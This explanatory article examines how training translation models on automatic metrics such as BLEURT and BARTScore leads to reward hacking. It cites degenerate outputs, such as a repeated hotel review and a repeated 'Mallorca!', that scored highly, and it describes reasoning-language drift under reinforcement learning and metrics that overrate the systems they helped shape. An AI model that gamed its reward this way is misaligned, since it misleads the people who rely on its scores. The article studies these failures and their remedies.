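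BLEU can also fall while translations improve. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared BLEU and BLEURT as rewards. BLEURT is a neural network that predicts human ratings of a translation by comparing it with a reference. The table gives results for translation into English.

| Reward | German, BLEU | German, BLEURT | Russian, BLEU | Russian, BLEURT | Japanese, BLEU | Japanese, BLEURT |
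|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.21 | 0.167 | 34.20 | 0.086 | 28.81 | 0.154 |
| BLEU | 30.98 | 0.164 | 35.11 | 0.094 | 28.92 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT | 28.94 | 0.195 | 33.07 | 0.155 | 20.75 | 0.202 |

Human judges who compared translations in pairs found that the models trained on BLEURT left out less of the source's meaning, although the effect on overall accuracy was uneven and fluency did not clearly improve. Anyone relying on BLEU would have rejected these models, especially the Japanese one, which lost eight points.

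### Translations that fool a learned metric

Metrics such as BLEURT usually agree with human ratings better than BLEU does. But that agreement holds for ordinary translations, and training can produce very different text. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise a translation model for each of six metrics, in six language directions.

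Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. It produced one version for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. This text scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on BLEURT even when the reference was "123" or "May the sunshine always be with you".

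Yan and colleagues trace the failure partly to training data. The translation model was trained on many hotel reviews, so it could easily produce such sentences. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's training data, much of it generated automatically, had a similar bias.

BARTScore, which relies on a language model's probabilities, failed in another way. A German-to-English translation model trained to maximize it ended up repeating "Mallorca!" over and over. This output probably scored high because repetitive text is easy to predict.

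The failures depended on the language as well as the metric. Training on BLEURT collapsed for translation from English into German and Chinese. In all three directions into English, it also raised scores on COMET, another network that predicts human ratings. This increase is consistent with the human judgements in the 2021 comparison. Training on COMET never caused a collapse, but it lowered BLEU in every direction.

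### Why optimisation finds a metric's errors

A simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose the metric's score for an output is its true quality plus an error:

$$R = Q + E$$

Choosing the output with the highest R favours both high quality and large positive error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then scores on average 2.50 above the mean, half from quality and half from error. The improvement is real, but the metric overstates it by a factor of two.

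A second metric measures the true gain of 1.25 only if its errors are uncorrelated with the first metric's. If the correlation is 0.5, the second metric measures a gain of 1.87.

A collapse requires much larger errors than this model assumes. Suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets an extremely high score. A set of 16 samples will include such an output only about 0.16% of the time. Training draws samples over thousands of steps, so it is more likely to produce one, and it then makes that output more probable. A metric that is useful for choosing between a few translations can therefore be dangerous as a long-term training target.

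The reward also places no direct limit on anything it doesn't score. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems often rewards only the final answer, not the written reasoning before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this lets a model's language drift arbitrarily far from human language, while likelihood training on a fixed set of examples limits the drift. In one of their examples, a small model's reasoning confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They found more drift with reinforcement learning than with likelihood training when the task required behaviour that the original model could not already produce.

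Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers, so a model that reasoned in perfect English but stopped making human mistakes would also count as having drifted. The proof therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. But they cite some practical evidence of a trade-off. DeepSeek found that penalising a reasoning model for mixing languages made its text more readable but hurt its performance.

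### Metrics that overrate the systems they shaped

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* for using the same metric, or related ones, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They tested it with minimum Bayes risk decoding, where a metric picks one of 20 candidate translations. The table shows their English-to-Chinese results. The metric chrF counts matching sequences of characters, so like BLEU it measures surface overlap.

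| How the system chose its output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Highest expected COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Highest expected BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Outputs chosen with either neural metric scored higher on that metric but lower on the other neural metric and both overlap metrics. In the other three language directions tested, the neural metrics agreed. That agreement could reflect better translations, shared errors or both.

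Sentence-level scores help separate these explanations. When Pombal and colleagues replaced a model with a larger one, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved in more than 70% of cases. When they used COMET to choose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and many more sentences improved on COMET while getting worse on chrF. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, but less. COMET scores were also too high relative to human scores, so chrF's weaknesses alone don't explain the disagreement.

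The chosen translations may still have been better than greedy ones, because a better translation can also have an inflated score, as in the example with 16 candidates. Human raters have often preferred translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding with neural metrics.

Language models used as judges showed the same bias. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

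Using a metric to select training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 sentence pairs chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics also scored selected data above random data. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to distort evaluation more when a metric chooses the final outputs than when it only influences training, but the hotel reviews are a clear exception.

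### How well the remedies work

**Mixing in likelihood** has the most consistent support. It restored readability for Paulus and colleagues. In Edunov and colleagues' main experiments, it raised validation ROUGE-2 from 17.34 to 18.05 compared with training on expected risk alone. Yan and colleagues got their best results with BLEURT when likelihood made up 40% or 60% of the loss. This prevented the collapse and also raised other neural metrics. Mixing in likelihood limits the damage from training on a metric, but it does not ensure that the metric improves the output. Google's translation loss also included likelihood, and its human ratings did not improve.

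**Combining metrics** helps when their errors differ. In the example above, averaging two metrics with unrelated errors would raise the true gain from 1.25 to 1.44 and reduce the part of the score gain due to error from 1.25 to 0.72. Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares words using representations from a pretrained network. With BLEURT alone, the outputs had only as much variety as about 96 equally common sentences, but with either combination the repeated sentences disappeared and nearly every output was different. They didn't have people rate these translations, and they note that their method cannot detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

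A held-out metric gives a fairer evaluation only if it differs enough from the reward. BLEURT and COMET have similar designs and training data, so one is a weak check on the other. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses systems the metric did not influence to learn how its scores usually relate to those of other metrics, then predicts a corrected score for the affected system. On 2024 test data, this method ranked systems and single translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs.

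Human evaluation remains the final check in the main annual translation competition. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their outputs. The official ranking relied on professional annotators instead (Kocmi et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

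Better metrics would also help, but a metric that ranks systems well isn't necessarily a good reward. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while established reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. Training needs accurate scores for individual outputs, because errors that average out over a test set can still distort each update. Comparing candidates directly may help. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that round-robin voting between candidates agreed with human judgements much better than standard metric-based ways of choosing a translation.

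### Conditions under which metric training has helped

The metric has to track the goal even for the unusual outputs that training may produce. BLEURT did this fairly well for translation into English but not for translation from English into German, so success in one setting does not show that a metric is safe in another.

The metric must also add information that likelihood lacks, such as how much worse some coreference errors are than others. If all errors are about equally bad, training on the metric is less useful.

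Metric training has worked best as a short final stage for a model that already produces good outputs. Yan and colleagues first trained an English-to-German model on likelihood for 163,000 steps. When they then trained it on COMET, its COMET score peaked after another 550 steps. With BLEURT as the target instead, the BLEURT score kept rising for 5,750 steps, by which time the translations had collapsed.

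Researchers also need to measure quality with something other than the reward, ideally during training as well as at the end. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on the metric it was trained on. For BLEURT, that was the version that wrote hotel reviews, and a BLEU score of zero would have revealed the problem immediately.
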